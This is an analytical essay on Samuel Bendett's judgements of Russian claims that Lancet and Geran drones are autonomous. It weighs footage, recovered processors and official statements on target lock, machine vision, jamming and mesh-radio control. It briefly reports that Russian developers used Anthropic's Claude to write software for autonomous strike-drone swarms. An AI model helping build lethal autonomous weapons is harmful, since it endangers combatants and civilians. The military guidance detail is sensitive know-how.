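# Samuel Bendett on Russia's Lancet and Geran drones: claimed autonomy, evidence and mass production

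## Who Samuel Bendett is and how he judges Russian claims about AI weapons

Samuel Bendett is an American analyst of Russian military technology, especially drones, ground robots and the use of artificial intelligence (AI) in weapons. He is an adviser in the Russia Studies Program at CNA, a research organisation that works largely for the US military. He also holds posts at two Washington think tanks, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) and the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). CNAS's *Russia Technology Expert Says Ukraine's Drone War Erased the Front Line* (2026), an August notice of a podcast interview, lists all three affiliations. He previously worked for the US Congress and at the National Defense University, and has native fluency in Russian, according to CNA's *Samuel Bendett*. With Edmonds and six other colleagues, he wrote CNA's survey of the field,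 *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in Russia* (2021). He relies mostly on what Russians publish in their own language: ministry statements, news reports, and articles by serving and retired officers.

The Lancet is a small loitering munition, an expendable armed drone that can circle while its crew looks for a target, then dive into it and explode. It is made by ZALA, part of the Kalashnikov group. At a public event in May 2025, transcribed in CSIS's *The Russia-Ukraine Drone War* (2025), Bendett said weapons of this type have a range of 15 to 20 kilometres at the low end and up to 70 at the high end. Russian crews use them to hit targets well behind the line of contact and to disrupt supply and communications.

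The Geran, much larger than the Lancet, is Russia's version of the Shahed, a one-way attack drone that Russia first imported from Iran in 2022 and now manufactures at home. Bendett put its range at several hundred to more than 1,500 kilometres, enough to reach all of Ukraine. Russian forces can launch several hundred at once alongside missiles, and they usually send them to fixed coordinates. "Autonomous" could mean something quite different for each weapon, because the word covers several jobs that a person or software might do.

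### Four tasks inside the word "autonomous"

Navigation means getting the drone to the right area. Recognition means assigning a shape in the camera image to a class, such as "tank" or "truck". Holding a lock means keeping the drone aimed at one object while both move. The remaining task is deciding to attack that object, rather than the one beside it or nothing at all. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* makes a similar division, and includes navigation without GPS, image recognition and target locking among the tasks machine learning can help with. According to the institute, a human operator still has to identify the target and retrain the software for new surroundings.

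Suppose a Russian reconnaissance drone films what looks like a howitzer under some trees, 40 kilometres behind the front, and a crew launches a loitering munition towards it. A person has chosen the area. Software on board keeps the munition level and on course, and the operator corrects the route. Near the trees, software may also help the operator interpret the video. Kateryna Bondar, a CSIS researcher who spoke before Bendett at the same event, explained that an added chip on Ukrainian drones analyses the video in flight, so the operator sees a picture the software has already processed. The software may label the shape a gun, but the operator judges whether it is a gun, a decoy or a farm trailer, and approves the attack.

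After that approval, software stays locked on the chosen object and steers the drone through the last part of its flight. Engineers call this terminal guidance. Jamming the radio link no longer stops the drone because it no longer needs instructions. Gregory Allen, who moderated the event, compared this to a heat-seeking missile, except that the drone follows a camera image instead of a jet engine's heat, and Bendett agreed.

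In this strike, software does much of the flying, all of the final steering and some of the target recognition, but it doesn't decide what to attack. Footage of a drone with no radio link flying into a vehicle therefore shows that something on board was steering, but not whether a person had picked that vehicle half a minute earlier.

A drone flying to fixed coordinates navigates far more autonomously than the loitering munition, and may cover a thousand kilometres with nobody at the controls. But a person chose the coordinates before launch, and the drone does not recognise or select anything. In the argument about AI weapons, full autonomy requires a drone to select and attack a particular target without a person approving that target. Meduza (2026), a Russian news outlet summarising a *New York Times* investigation, reports Ukrainian findings that a Russian Molniya drone did this in July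 2026.

### What Russian officials mean by "AI" and "swarm"

Much of Bendett's work consists of asking which of these tasks a Russian statement is about. The vocabulary makes this difficult even when the statement is honest. In a talk transcribed in CNAS's *Russian Advances in Military Automation and AI* (2020), he said the Russian defence ministry divided its AI research into three areas. One was neural networks, software that learns patterns from examples and that most Western readers now associate with "AI". The others were heuristic search, which finds a workable answer quickly when exact methods are too slow, and knowledge-based systems, which apply what human experts already know. The ministry also spoke of "expert systems", an older type of knowledge-based system.

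A rule-based autopilot might contain the instruction "if the signal is lost, climb and turn for home". It needs no training and can do nothing its programmers did not foresee, but a Russian official who calls it AI may be entirely sincere. Allen told the CSIS audience that he had learned this from Bendett some seven or eight years before. Allen had been excited by machine-translated Russian documents about military AI, and Bendett had to explain that the term could cover more than machine learning.

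"Swarm" needs the same care. Strictly, a swarm is a set of drones that coordinate among themselves. Bendett said in May 2025 that Russians use the word for any group of drones, and that "almost always there's at least one operator behind each drone" in the group, though a single pilot can sometimes direct several. He was describing current practice, and he also mentioned training in early swarm tactics, with unclear results. Militarnyi's *Russians Used Claude to Develop Software for Drone Swarms* (2026) reports that the AI company Anthropic identified a group of Russian developers who had used its Claude model to write software for an autonomous swarm of strike drones. Writing such software doesn't mean it has been used in combat, but this group seems to have meant "swarm" in the strict sense.

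Bendett also called the Russian government and military's statements on AI "hyperbolic" and added that the actual data was probably classified. An official who wants to impress a minister, a buyer or an enemy will overstate what a weapon can do, while one who wants to keep a working system secret will say little or nothing. Allen made the point about secrecy at the event when he spoke of an incentive to deceive, since Russia does not want outsiders to have an accurate picture of its capabilities. Analysts therefore can't discount every Russian claim by a fixed amount, because some claims may have nothing behind them and Russia may have real capabilities it hasn't announced.

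Bendett judges Russian claims by comparing what officials announce with what soldiers are seen to use. This changed his assessment of Marker, a ground robot and flagship project of Russia's Advanced Research Foundation. In his 2020 CNAS talk, he mostly relayed the developers' plan for Marker to become a fully autonomous weapon whose operator would only have to designate a target. Three years later, Marker had gone to eastern Ukraine for trials, and Bendett (2023), in *Roles and Implications of AI in the Russian-Ukrainian Conflict*, thought it more likely to serve as a stationary platform for tethered reconnaissance drones than to drive itself towards targets it had chosen. He treated the KUB-BLA, another Russian loitering munition, in the same way. Its alleged ability to find targets by itself had caused alarm in 2022, but the weapon appeared rarely and often failed, and nothing in its use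 confirmed the claim. He was similarly unpersuaded by reports of neural networks aboard the Lancet.

### The limits of public sources

This method has an obvious weakness, which Bendett acknowledges. CNAS's *The Role of AI in Russia's Confrontation with the West* (2024), his longest treatment of the subject for that institution, relies mainly on public statements and Russian-language media, including the writing of military academics. These sources are good evidence of what Russian officers argue about and want to buy, but much weaker evidence of what a particular drone did in combat. The programme that guides Russian military robotics, which the ministry launched in 2014, is classified, so Bendett's statement that it "no doubt" discusses autonomy and AI is an inference, though a reasonable one.

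Bendett also has less Russian material to work with than he once did. In a December 2025 interview with Scott Douglas Jacobsen for International Policy Digest, *How Ukraine Became the World's Most Recorded War*, he says that Russian military publications discussed AI fairly openly before 2022. He says researchers now have to search widely, sometimes through a VPN or in semi-restricted sources, and the Russian papers that do appear are generally superficial. An article on military AI may spend three-quarters of its length summarising Western work on American or NATO programmes. The defence ministry announced a centre for military AI in 2022, but Bendett says he has heard nothing about it since.

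With so little evidence, Bendett reasons by analogy that if Ukraine is pursuing a technology, Russia must be pursuing it too. Russian officials' statements from before the invasion support this as a guess about intentions, but it doesn't help with the harder question of how far Russia has got. For some weapons, almost all the evidence comes from Ukraine. Bendett notes that Russia does not publicly acknowledge the V2U, a drone that Ukrainian reports describe as AI-guided, and that what is known of it comes mainly from Ukrainian sources. In such cases, specialising in Russian publications gives an analyst no special advantage, and wreckage and the findings of people who take it apart are more useful.

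### How his judgement moved between 2023 and 2025

In July 2023 Bendett wrote that there were "few, if any, examples of Russia's visible practical application of AI in this war". He was saying that the public record did not support the Russian claims, not that Russia had no such technology. He added that the lack of proof, or even of official admission, made it difficult to determine whether the military was using AI in the ways reported.

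By May 2024 he was more definite about development. The CNAS paper states that the Russian military was giving loitering munitions, aerial drones and some ground robots greater capabilities, including AI. It also says it is difficult to estimate whether the ministry had actually used AI-enabled weapons in Ukraine, and notes a frequent and significant gap between Russia's stated and actual military capabilities. These findings are compatible because a ministry can fund a feature, and a factory can install it, well before anyone can show that it works in combat.

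A year later, at the CSIS event, he cited "more and more evidence" of Russian drones with target lock and terminal guidance, which could fly at a target on their own once the operator had approved it. But he said, "These are not autonomous UAVs" (uncrewed aerial vehicles, or drones). He explained that they could not fly on their own and still needed an operator to direct them and approve the target. In terms of the four tasks, he now accepted that software was holding the lock and doing some simple image recognition, but he said a person still made the decision.

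In the December 2025 interview, Bendett told Jacobsen that most drones on both sides were still under human control and that he had not yet seen fully autonomous swarms or "widespread AI-enabled systems operating independently". "Most" and "widespread" make this slightly less absolute than his flat statement in May. He also mentioned reports of limited, small-scale use of drones that could carry out parts of a mission from preloaded data or onboard processing, with human oversight of the decision to engage. He said progress was slow because the front is so full of jamming and physical countermeasures, and changes so quickly, that software often responds worse than a human pilot would. He thought a shortage of soldiers might speed it up, because Russia will continue infantry assaults for as long as it has the men and will probably turn to a higher-tech approach if it runs out.

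That interview came out seven months before the Molniya strike, so Bendett could not have been assessing the strike in it. His CSIS colleague Bondar addressed the question in April 2026, in CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, and found that Russia was moving incrementally towards autonomous decision-making. Like Bendett, she warned that visibility was limited.

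### Who should make the final decision

In 2023 Bendett wrote that operators in Ukraine were still making the final decisions, with AI supplying analysis, and that this human-centred approach was essential to the West's ethical use of the technology. In 2020 he had summarised the official Russian position in similar terms, as a promise that a human would always be part of the decision cycle, even while the ministry planned fully autonomous weapons for the future. He later told Fox News that Russian developers expected to move slowly towards as little human involvement as possible.

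In the interview with Jacobsen, Bendett said the main ethical difficulty is letting a system decide what is or is not a target. In a place like Ukraine, where civilians and combatants are hard to tell apart, it may choose wrongly, and then it is unclear who is responsible. He also worried that an enemy could hack such a system and turn it against its own side.

Some Russian officials argue the reverse. Bendett has quoted Vitaly Davydov, deputy director of the Advanced Research Foundation, as saying that robots will come to act faster, more accurately and more selectively than people. If so, part of the case for a human decision would weaken, and Bendett concedes that people, too, often become disoriented on this battlefield. Even with a very accurate machine, the question of responsibility would remain. Military pressure, however, favors more autonomy. Operators are themselves targets and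 their radio links can be jammed, and Bendett accepts that minimizing the connection between drone and operator is currently the most viable approach. Target lock does that for the last part of the flight while a person still chooses the target, but a drone that chose its own targets would need no connection at all.

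## What was claimed for the Lancet and what the evidence shows

A Lancet strike usually begins with another drone. Russian crews send longer-range reconnaissance aircraft, such as the Orlan-10 or SuperCam, to look for guns, radars and vehicles, and launch a Lancet when they find a target, according to the Kyiv Independent's *How Russia’s homegrown Lancet drone became so feared in Ukraine* (2023). Two soldiers operate the Lancet. They unfold it, launch it from a catapult and guide it using its nose camera, according to *Russian Lancet-3 Kamikaze Drone Filled with Foreign Parts*, Faragasso's study of recovered drones for the Institute for Science and International Security.

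A reconnaissance drone often stays over the target while the Lancet approaches. Mironov (2026), in *В ВС РФ рассказали о связке дронов ZALA и "Ланцет"*, quotes a Russian operator whose crew keeps a ZALA drone above the target to relay the radio signal. The operator said this had let them guide a Lancet almost to the ground. Once the camera shows the target clearly, the operator puts a frame around it and the software locks on. The Lancet then dives, at a stated top speed of about 300 kilometres an hour, while the software keeps it aimed at the target.

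Watts and Bode (2023) note in *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue (v.1)* that a Lancet-3 can also fly to satellite coordinates or under manual control, and that Russian sources mention a further mode called "combined technology". In *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, the longer study that accompanies the catalogue, Bode and Watts (2023) cite a press account of this mode, in which the drone flies to a holding area and finds a target with its own camera, without human guidance. The dispute over the Lancet is about whether any crew has used it this way in combat.

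### When jamming cuts the radio link

Suppose a Lancet is still ten kilometres from a self-propelled gun when jamming breaks its link. The operator loses the picture, and the drone has no target to track. It can keep flying, and if the crew entered the gun's coordinates before launch, it may still hit that spot. If the gun has driven away, it is probably safe unless the link comes back or the drone can find a target by itself.

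If the link breaks after the drone locks onto a target, the drone continues its attack. But the operator can no longer correct the aim if the lock shifts to another object, or call off the attack if a civilian van pulls up beside the targeted gun in the last seconds.

In June 2026 ZALA told the news agency TASS that its guidance system, IRRA, lets a Lancet complete an attack without human involvement when the link is cut, as Balakirev reported in *Zala* (2026). The more natural reading is that a Lancet already locked on to a target keeps that lock despite jamming, since completing an attack presupposes that someone has begun one. That would fall short of full autonomy, though the statement sounds like a claim of it. ZALA did not define when an attack begins, so its words could just about cover a drone that has been launched but has not yet locked on to anything.

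### Who claimed what, from 2019 to 2023

Bolder claims had been circulating for years. ZALA, its parent Kalashnikov and Kalashnikov's owner, the state conglomerate Rostec, were promoting their own product, but their claims at least had named sources, unlike those in the Telegram posts.

| Date | Who made the claim | Claim | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2019 | ZALA | It is developing software that recognises objects by class or type in real time | Watts and Bode |
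| 2022 | News media and analysts, mainly in English | The KUB-BLA carries this software and identifies targets with it | Bode and Watts |
| June 2022 | Rostec spokesperson | The Lancet-3 is "highly autonomous" and its optics help it find and destroy a target | Watts and Bode |
| November 2022 | Sergey Chemezov, head of Rostec | The Lancet can reconnoitre and attack autonomously | Watts and Bode |
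| June 2023 | Telegram channels | A scout Lancet finds targets with neural networks and passes them to a strike Lancet | Bendett |
| July 2023 | Aleksandr Zakharov, ZALA's chief designer, on the state channel Rossiya-1 | A new type, Izdeliye-53, has passed battlefield tests with no human involvement | Kyiv Independent |
| October 2023 | Telegram channels | Izdeliye-53 has made its first strike | Kyiv Independent |

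Bode and Watts traced the KUB-BLA claim to a Kalashnikov fact sheet about ZALA's recognition software, but the sheet does not mention the KUB-BLA. Other writers had apparently attributed the software to that drone. Photographs of unexploded KUB-BLAs in Kyiv in March 2022 support Bendett's objection that the weapon often failed. The fact sheet's omission is stronger evidence against the claim, because an unreliable drone can still carry recognition software.

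Some doubt remains about whether the KUB-BLA searches for its own targets. Kalashnikov said it attacks coordinates that the crew enters by hand or takes from an image. Some analysts took this to mean that a crew could load pictures of a target, such as an Abrams tank, and leave the drone to search for a match. In their catalogue, Watts and Bode thought both targeting methods suggested a human in the loop, meaning a person who authorises the strike. Their longer study, published a month later, is more cautious. They write that if the drone does search for a match, it is unclear whether anyone checks the object before the attack.

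Bendett took the June 2023 claim about scout Lancets more seriously. The posts described convolutional neural networks, a type designed for images, and he granted that the arrangement might sound technically credible. But he wrote that in practice other drones, usually a ZALA model or an Orlan-10, did the Lancet's scouting. Ukrainian sources support this. Faragasso cites Ukrainian military guidance from February 2023, according to which Lancets struck while Russian reconnaissance drones were operating. In November 2023 Valerii Zaluzhnyi, then Ukraine's commander-in-chief, described Lancets aiming at targets that other drones had illuminated.

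This refutes the claim that two Lancets work as partners, but a Lancet that relies on an Orlan-10 to find the target may still run a neural network during its final approach. Bendett's caution on that point was reasonable in July 2023, though part of it was soon out of date. According to the Institute for the Study of War, Russia first used machine vision, the image software behind target lock, on the Lancet-3 in the second half of that year.

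### Izdeliye-53 and the promised swarm

Zakharov claimed far more in the Rossiya-1 report of 16 July 2023. He said ZALA had already tested Izdeliye-53, which folds into a launch tube, on the battlefield "in fully autonomous mode, without the involvement of humans". ZALA added that several dozen of these drones could fly together, communicate through "neural networks", and find and rank targets among themselves. That would be a swarm in the strict sense. The programme showed the drones folded in their tubes and one blurry shot of a launch, but used animation for the flight.

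Bendett does not seem to have answered Zakharov directly. His essay of 20 July, four days after the broadcast, does not mention Izdeliye-53. It describes drones on both sides flying in groups with one or several pilots, and treats swarms that fly themselves to targets as a natural next step. The Kyiv Independent interviewed him that autumn for an article that discussed the new drone at length, but it quotes him only on the existing Lancet, which he called "a relatively capable system that keeps getting improved". His later statements that he had seen no fully autonomous swarms come closest to a reply.

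Andrii Yusov, a spokesman for Ukrainian military intelligence, said on 3 November 2023 that there was no evidence of mass use of the drone. Faragasso also reports that no evidence of its actual use had emerged. Neither statement rules out a few trials, and even a small trial would be enough to make Zakharov's claim true. But he gave no recording, date or place for the tests, so the claim cannot be checked.

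### What the footage can prove

Telegram channels presented a video as the debut of the Izdeliye-53. It shows a drone's dive on a Czech-made Vampire rocket launcher. A box marks the launcher, and a message in Russian indicates a target lock. The Kyiv Independent took this to imply that the drone had found and engaged the target autonomously, but added that nobody had independently verified the use of an Izdeliye-53.

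According to Defence Blog's *Ukraine raises concerns over AI-powered “Lancet” drone*, which draws on the Ukrainian outlet Defense Express, the operator first keeps the launcher inside a large square frame. A green border then forms around it, the words "target acquired" appear, and the crosshair stays on the launcher until impact. If that account is right, a person chose the launcher and software then tracked it. The drone also appeared to have two sets of X-shaped wings of equal length, like an ordinary Lancet. Defense Express suggested that ZALA might have upgraded the existing model with new software.

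The Institute for the Study of War describes footage of a failed Lancet-3 strike from January 2024. The drone locks on to an armoured vehicle, then turns aside at the last minute and hits a pile of debris. Software was probably steering, since an operator is unlikely to have chosen the debris. The mistake also suggests that the software could not reliably recognise what it was following. A program that only matches a patch of the picture from one moment to the next can slip to a similar patch nearby, whereas one that reliably recognised vehicles ought to have detected the change.

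SOFX's *Russia’s Lancet Drone May Have Autonomous Targeting Capabilities* (2024), a summary of press reports from 1 March, says that Lancet videos had begun to show the names of vehicles instead of a general "target lock" message. The software apparently distinguished a Gvozdika self-propelled gun from a Leopard 2 tank. SOFX thought this might help a Lancet select targets without direct human intervention, but noted that scout drones still found the target first.

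A correct label on the screen is good evidence of automatic target recognition, which is harder than following a patch of pixels. But the last few seconds of video could look the same whether the operator framed a vehicle before the software labelled it, the software labelled everything in view and the operator chose, or the drone labelled a tank and attacked it without approval. Longer, uncut recordings would help distinguish these cases, especially if they included the operator's controls.

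Video from a Lancet's own camera survives because the drone transmitted it before exploding, so the video link must have worked until the last frame, even if jamming had blocked the operator's commands. Such footage can't show what a Lancet does when it is completely cut off, which is when independent targeting would matter most. Footage of the impact from a second drone overhead would show only what the Lancet hit.

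A Ukrainian air defence specialist told the Kyiv Independent that the Lancet "sees the silhouette from far away", even when equipment is hidden in bushes. From the ground, he had no way to tell whether software or a Russian soldier watching a screen had spotted the equipment. The Institute for the Study of War found that combat footage showed Lancets hitting some artillery and rocket launchers but did not show them attacking camouflaged targets.

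The same difficulty came up again in August 2026, when Lenta.ru's *Интеллектуальное наведение «Ланцета» оценили* (2026) relayed a post by the Telegram channel *Voennaya Khronika* about a strike by Russia's 42nd Motor Rifle Division. From the detection range and other indirect signs, the channel supposed that the drone collects several measurements of an object and then classifies it as suitable to attack. If so, the software both identifies vehicles and assesses whether to strike them. But this was an outsider's guess from a video, and a drone that classifies an object as suitable may still wait for its operator before attacking.

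### What a recovered processor can prove

Wreckage avoids some of these problems because no one has edited it for publication. In March 2023 Ukrainian authorities displayed the inside of a downed Lancet, which contained chips from the American companies Nvidia and Xilinx. Faragasso identifies the Nvidia part as a Jetson TX2, a compact computer for AI work. He writes that Russian designers could program it to identify potential targets better, pass that information to the operator and help make the strike accurate.

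His summary goes further, saying that the module enables the Lancet to seek and track objects autonomously, alone or in groups, but no circuit board can show that. The body of the study says only that the drone can "reportedly" do this in groups, citing a *Forbes* article on the "swarming" Lancet from 18 July 2023, two days after the Rossiya-1 broadcast. The study seems to present ZALA's publicity as a finding about wreckage. If so, the broadcast and the study are not independent confirmations of the claim.

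The dates also show that the processor alone is weak evidence of what the Lancet could do. Ukrainians found it in March 2023, some months before the first videos of a lock and about a year before the vehicle names appeared. During that time the Lancet had a computer that could run recognition software, but there was no public sign that it did so reliably. The delay is consistent with Defense Express's suggestion that the later improvement came through software. Russia could therefore add further functions without making changes to the circuit board that an investigator would notice.

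Investigators would need the program stored on the module or a record of the flight to establish who chooses the target. They could check the program to see whether an attack requires an operator's command, or the flight record to see whether one arrived. Ukrainska Pravda's *A scalpel against air defences* (2026) includes a photograph by the radio specialist Serhii Beskrestnov of Lancet debris in Kyiv "with AI tags on board". The article does not explain the tags, which are weaker evidence than a processor.

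### Two outside assessments

In June 2025, the Institute for the Study of War found that drones with machine vision still relied on an operator, which agrees with Bendett's judgement a few days earlier. The institute also noted that while the Lancet's lock was giving trouble, Russian developers put effort into drones controlled through a fibre-optic cable, which jamming can't affect. It thought the developers probably wanted an advantage without waiting for machine vision to mature.

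By then, however, its evidence on the Lancet was more than a year old. Its examples come from late 2023 and the first two months of 2024, and it does not discuss the vehicle names that appeared soon afterwards. Its conclusion is therefore better supported for the early lock than for the Lancet of 2025. The institute also passed on a report of a different Russian drone that needed no approval for its final strike, so it was not sceptical of every Russian weapon.

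Watts and Bode's catalogue of 24 loitering munitions is older still, with sources that stop in January 2023, but it is useful because it covers both the advertised capabilities and the operator's controls. ZALA advertises the Lancet-3 as able to locate and strike a target autonomously. In the same entry, Watts and Bode list a live video feed that lets the operator inspect a target before the strike, and they write that the targeting software seems to be meant mainly for stationary objects. They warn that they have not used these weapons or watched tests of them, and can't know whether armies have put the autonomous features into service.

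Bode and Watts also raise an objection to Bendett's emphasis on whether an operator approves the target. They argue that sensors and software can wear down human judgement until control is more nominal than meaningful, even when an operator still approves each target. An operator with a few seconds to decide, a poor picture and a box marked "Leopard 2" may simply accept the label. The Lancet would not be fully autonomous in that case, but the operator would have contributed very little to the decision. Public evidence does not show how often Russian operators reject what the software suggests.

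### Newer Lancets in 2026

The main model is now the Izdeliye-51, according to Ukrainska Pravda. It has a thermal camera, a laser sensor that lets it explode short of a protective net, and a system for dodging interceptor drones. It can fly 100 kilometres or more when other drones relay its signal. Dodging an interceptor is a form of autonomy in flight and is unrelated to who picks the target.

Crews still fly the Lancet in tandem with reconnaissance drones, and this has become a weakness. Brave1, Ukraine's defence technology cluster, told Ukrainska Pravda that Lancets were losing effectiveness largely because Ukrainian interceptors were bringing down both. Losing the reconnaissance drones would matter less if Lancets could routinely find their own targets. This gives modest support to Bendett's original point about scouting, since the interceptors destroy Lancets too.

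ZALA made its most recent claim on 11 November 2026, when it announced Arsenal, an onboard computer with AI software that fits all its drones (Lenta.ru, *Дроны ZALA ударят по цели без спутниковой навигации*, 2026). ZALA says Arsenal can search for, classify and track objects by itself, using ordinary and thermal cameras, and can work out its position without satellites by day or night. It can process video on board, so the drone does not have to send all the footage to the ground.

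If Arsenal works as described, a Lancet fitted with it could do part of the scouting that Bendett assigned to other aircraft. The announcement does not mention a decision to attack. According to the announcement, Arsenal displays the speed, size, direction and distance of moving objects on a screen, which suggests that ZALA expects a person to be watching. That is much less than Zakharov claimed on television in 2023. Even if Arsenal is compatible with every ZALA drone, Lancets at the front may not carry it yet.

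Three weeks earlier, on 21 October, Beskrestnov had reported that a new petrol-engined drone resembling the Lancet was at the front, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russian forces use new drone resembling Lancet at front* (2026). Its official name and specifications were still unknown.

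## How the Geran is guided, and which Russian drones select their own targets

A Lancet crew can watch its target through the drone's camera. The Gerans first launched at Ukraine, in 2022, had no camera and no way of sending information back, so their crews saw nothing after take-off. Russian engineers later added a camera and a radio link, which gave people more control over the drone in flight. They then added software that keeps the drone aimed at an object in the picture, which took over some of that control.

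### A preset route

CSIS's *From Shahed to Geran*, a history of the Geran's modifications, dates the drone's first documented use in Ukraine to September 2022. The early Geran used satellite navigation to follow a programmed path. Inertial sensors, which measure the drone's motion, kept it near that path when the satellite signal failed. People had no role after choosing the coordinates, so the drone was useful only against stationary targets.

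Jamming can disrupt only such a drone's satellite signal. A jammed Geran keeps flying, but it drifts and may miss by a wide margin. CSIS cites a Ukrainian Air Force official who claimed in early 2026 that electronic warfare could neutralise nearly half the Gerans launched in some night attacks. By then Russia had spent more than two years improving the antennas, which filter out interference from several directions at once, and had increased the number of receiving elements from four to sixteen.

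In October 2026 the Ukrainian radio specialist Serhii Beskrestnov warned that the jet-powered Geran-4 and Geran-5 now navigate without satellites by comparing the ground below with stored images, as RBC-Ukraine reported in *Шахеди почали "бачити" місцевість* (2026). Jamming does not affect this method. *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* (2026), a study by the Molfar Intelligence Institute, a Ukrainian research group, with the technology outlet AIN, notes that American Tomahawk cruise missiles used a version of it in the 1980s. A Geran that navigates this way can still be flying to a place that a person chose before launch.

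### A camera and a radio link

The first sign of a link appeared in November 2023, when a Geran came down with a 4G modem in a 3D-printed box taped to its tail. Ukrainian analysts thought the modem reported the drone's position over Ukraine's own mobile network. If the reports stopped before the drone reached its target, Russian planners could infer that air defences were nearby and send later drones around them. Luftlage, in *Networking the Shahed*, finds no evidence that Russia has ever sustained live control of a Geran through the mobile network.

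Mesh radio made live control of the Geran possible in the summer of 2025. Each drone relays signals for its neighbours, so a command can pass from drone to drone and take another path if one drops out. An operator far behind the front can watch the drone's video, make it circle, and choose a target that nobody knew about at launch. According to CSIS, Gerans of every series were using the network by early 2026.

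The Gerans' targets also changed. On 12 December 2025 a Geran hit the Turkish cargo ship *Cenk T* in the Odesa area, about 70 kilometres from Russian-occupied territory. On the night of 22 December another reportedly hit a moving train near Korosten, about 80 kilometres from Belarus. Fixed coordinates are no use against a moving train, so someone or something must have steered that drone in flight, most likely an operator. Luftlage describes Gerans with the cameras and antennas an operator would need, and a few days after the train strike President Volodymyr Zelensky said Russia had put control or relay stations on the roofs of apartment buildings in Belarus.

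Ukrainian military intelligence described a similar role for people in a Geran armed with an R-60 air-to-air missile. It thought the operator would probably watch the video and order the launch when an aircraft came within reach, after which the missile would home on the aircraft's heat by itself, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian intelligence reveals Russian Geran drone armed with missile* (2025).

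With a camera and a link, a person can choose the target late in the flight and change it, but the link gives Ukraine a second signal to jam. Mesh networks resist jamming better when many drones are in the air, but the video degrades as it passes through more of them, and according to Luftlage it is uncertain how reliable the links will be in combat. A Geran that loses its link can presumably still fly to coordinates loaded before launch, but it could no longer follow a moving target such as a train.

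### The MS series, June 2025

The first strong physical evidence of machine vision on a Shahed came from a drone that Ukrainian forces shot down in the Sumy region in June 2025. Stepanenko, Trotter and colleagues (2025), in *Russian Force Generation and Technological Adaptations Update June 27, 2025*, say the debris was found on 18 June. Beskrestnov published photographs the next day and said operators could control the drone by radio from up to 150 kilometres away, according to UAS Vision's *Russia’s New AI Shahed‑136 Drone Uses NVIDIA Jetson Orin AI Processor*. On 27 June, Ukrainian military intelligence released its own examination, which Khrystoforov (2025) reported in *Ukraine's Defence Intelligence reveals contents of new Shahed drone with AI*.

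The examiners called the drone the MS series. Inside they found an infrared camera, a radio modem, equipment for sending video, and an Nvidia Jetson Orin. The Orin is a small computer for AI work, newer than the related model in the Lancet. The drone's construction suggested it was made in Iran, possibly with Russian help on the upgrades. In Ukrinform's *New deadly Shaheds now fitted with camera, AI*, military intelligence says the computer is meant to compare the camera picture with stored models "for additional guidance or automatic target selection".

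Ukrainian commentators disagreed about which of those two purposes the computer served. One military channel described it as a self-guiding warhead for the final approach, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Reportedly Shoots Down Russia's New AI-Powered Shahed-136 Drone*. But Major General Klochkov of the Ukrainian army said the drone identified targets on its own, according to Tom's Hardware's *Russia allegedly field-testing deadly next-gen AI drone powered by Nvidia Jetson Orin*. The processor alone doesn't show which account is right, and the same was true of the Lancet's. The drone also carried a video link and a radio modem, which suggests that its designers expected someone to watch. Stepanenko and colleagues thought Russia might only have been testing the drone.

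### The Geran Seeker, mid-2026

A year later Beskrestnov described a variant called the Geran Seeker, or "Siker" in some translations. According to Shevchuk's *Russia is deploying new ‘Geran-Siker’ drones*, the Seeker is a module with several cameras, a mesh modem and target-tracking software on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap hobbyist computer. It fits the Geran-2, Geran-3 and Geran-4, and Beskrestnov saw it most often on the Geran-4. An operator designates the target, and the drone can then continue the attack without constant control. As with the Lancet, jamming the link can prevent the attack only before the drone locks onto the target.

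Military intelligence has published the Geran-4's components, including the modem, but it doesn't use the name "Seeker" and hasn't confirmed the automatic guidance. *Ukrainian intelligence identifies AI module in new Russian missile* (Levytska, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the agency identified a Honpho camera in the same jet-powered drone. CSIS notes that this camera model has built-in computer vision, which makes Beskrestnov's description more plausible but doesn't show how crews use the camera.

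### What comes from Russia and what comes from Ukraine

Unlike the claims about the Lancet, almost everything known about the Geran's machine vision comes from Ukrainians who took drones apart. Shevchuk cites military intelligence and Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian defence ministry adviser, but no manufacturer. When the Russian outlet Lenta.ru covered the Seeker on 1 July 2026, it also relied on Beskrestnov for the statement that the drone could recognise targets without an operator.

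Russian sources show that some Gerans carry cameras, but these sources don't include a manufacturer's claim that a Geran selects its own targets. According to UNITED24 Media, Russian media showed a Shahed-like drone with an optical system in its nose in the autumn of 2024. Luftlage notes that the Russian defence ministry has released more and more footage of Gerans hitting military targets near the front, and that a Russian Telegram channel posted video apparently from Gerans under operator control.

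Ukrainian military intelligence publishes lists of components found in Russian drones partly to help stop foreign electronics from reaching Russia, so it has a reason to draw attention to an American AI chip. This motive gives more reason to doubt how officials describe a chip's purpose than to doubt that the chip was there.

### Whether a Geran has chosen its own target

On 7 July 2026 Beskrestnov told Radio NV that full automation of Shaheds with AI was "only a matter of time", according to NV's *Russia adding AI to Molniya drones, Shahed integration next* (2026). He had described the Seeker's automatic recognition about a week earlier, so he evidently didn't think this amounted to a drone choosing its own targets. He repeated the forecast in an interview that Gwara Media (2026) reported on 4 September.

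Later reports come closer to describing what he predicted. Two weeks after that interview, DSnews.ua relayed his explanation, in *"Флеш" пояснив, коли нові "Шахеди" визначають свою ціль* (2026), that the target's size and the weather affect when a Seeker picks out its target. 24 Канал reported in *Новый "Шахед Сикер" обнаруживает цели за километры* (2026) that it does so from kilometres away. The Ukrainian verb in the first report, *vyznachaty*, can mean either "identify" or "determine", so it is unclear whether the drone recognises an object that an operator wants or chooses one itself. In late November the Molfar study said Ukrainian intelligence was reporting drones and cruise missiles that could search for and choose their own targets. Its title describes weapons that already do this, but its introduction uses the future tense.

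In the newest claim, from 3 December 2026, the Ukrainian military analyst Oleg Katkov described Geran-5s with "combat AI" that navigate without GPS and attack civilian sites (24 Канал, *Ориентируются без GPS и атакуют гражданские объекты*, 2026). The Geran-5 looks more like a small cruise missile than a Shahed, and Katkov classes it as one. If cheap chips are now finding its targets, Beskrestnov's forecast has come true within five months. But a drone that only navigates by pictures could make much the same strike on a civilian building if a crew had loaded the building's location. Examiners would need the drone's software to tell the difference.

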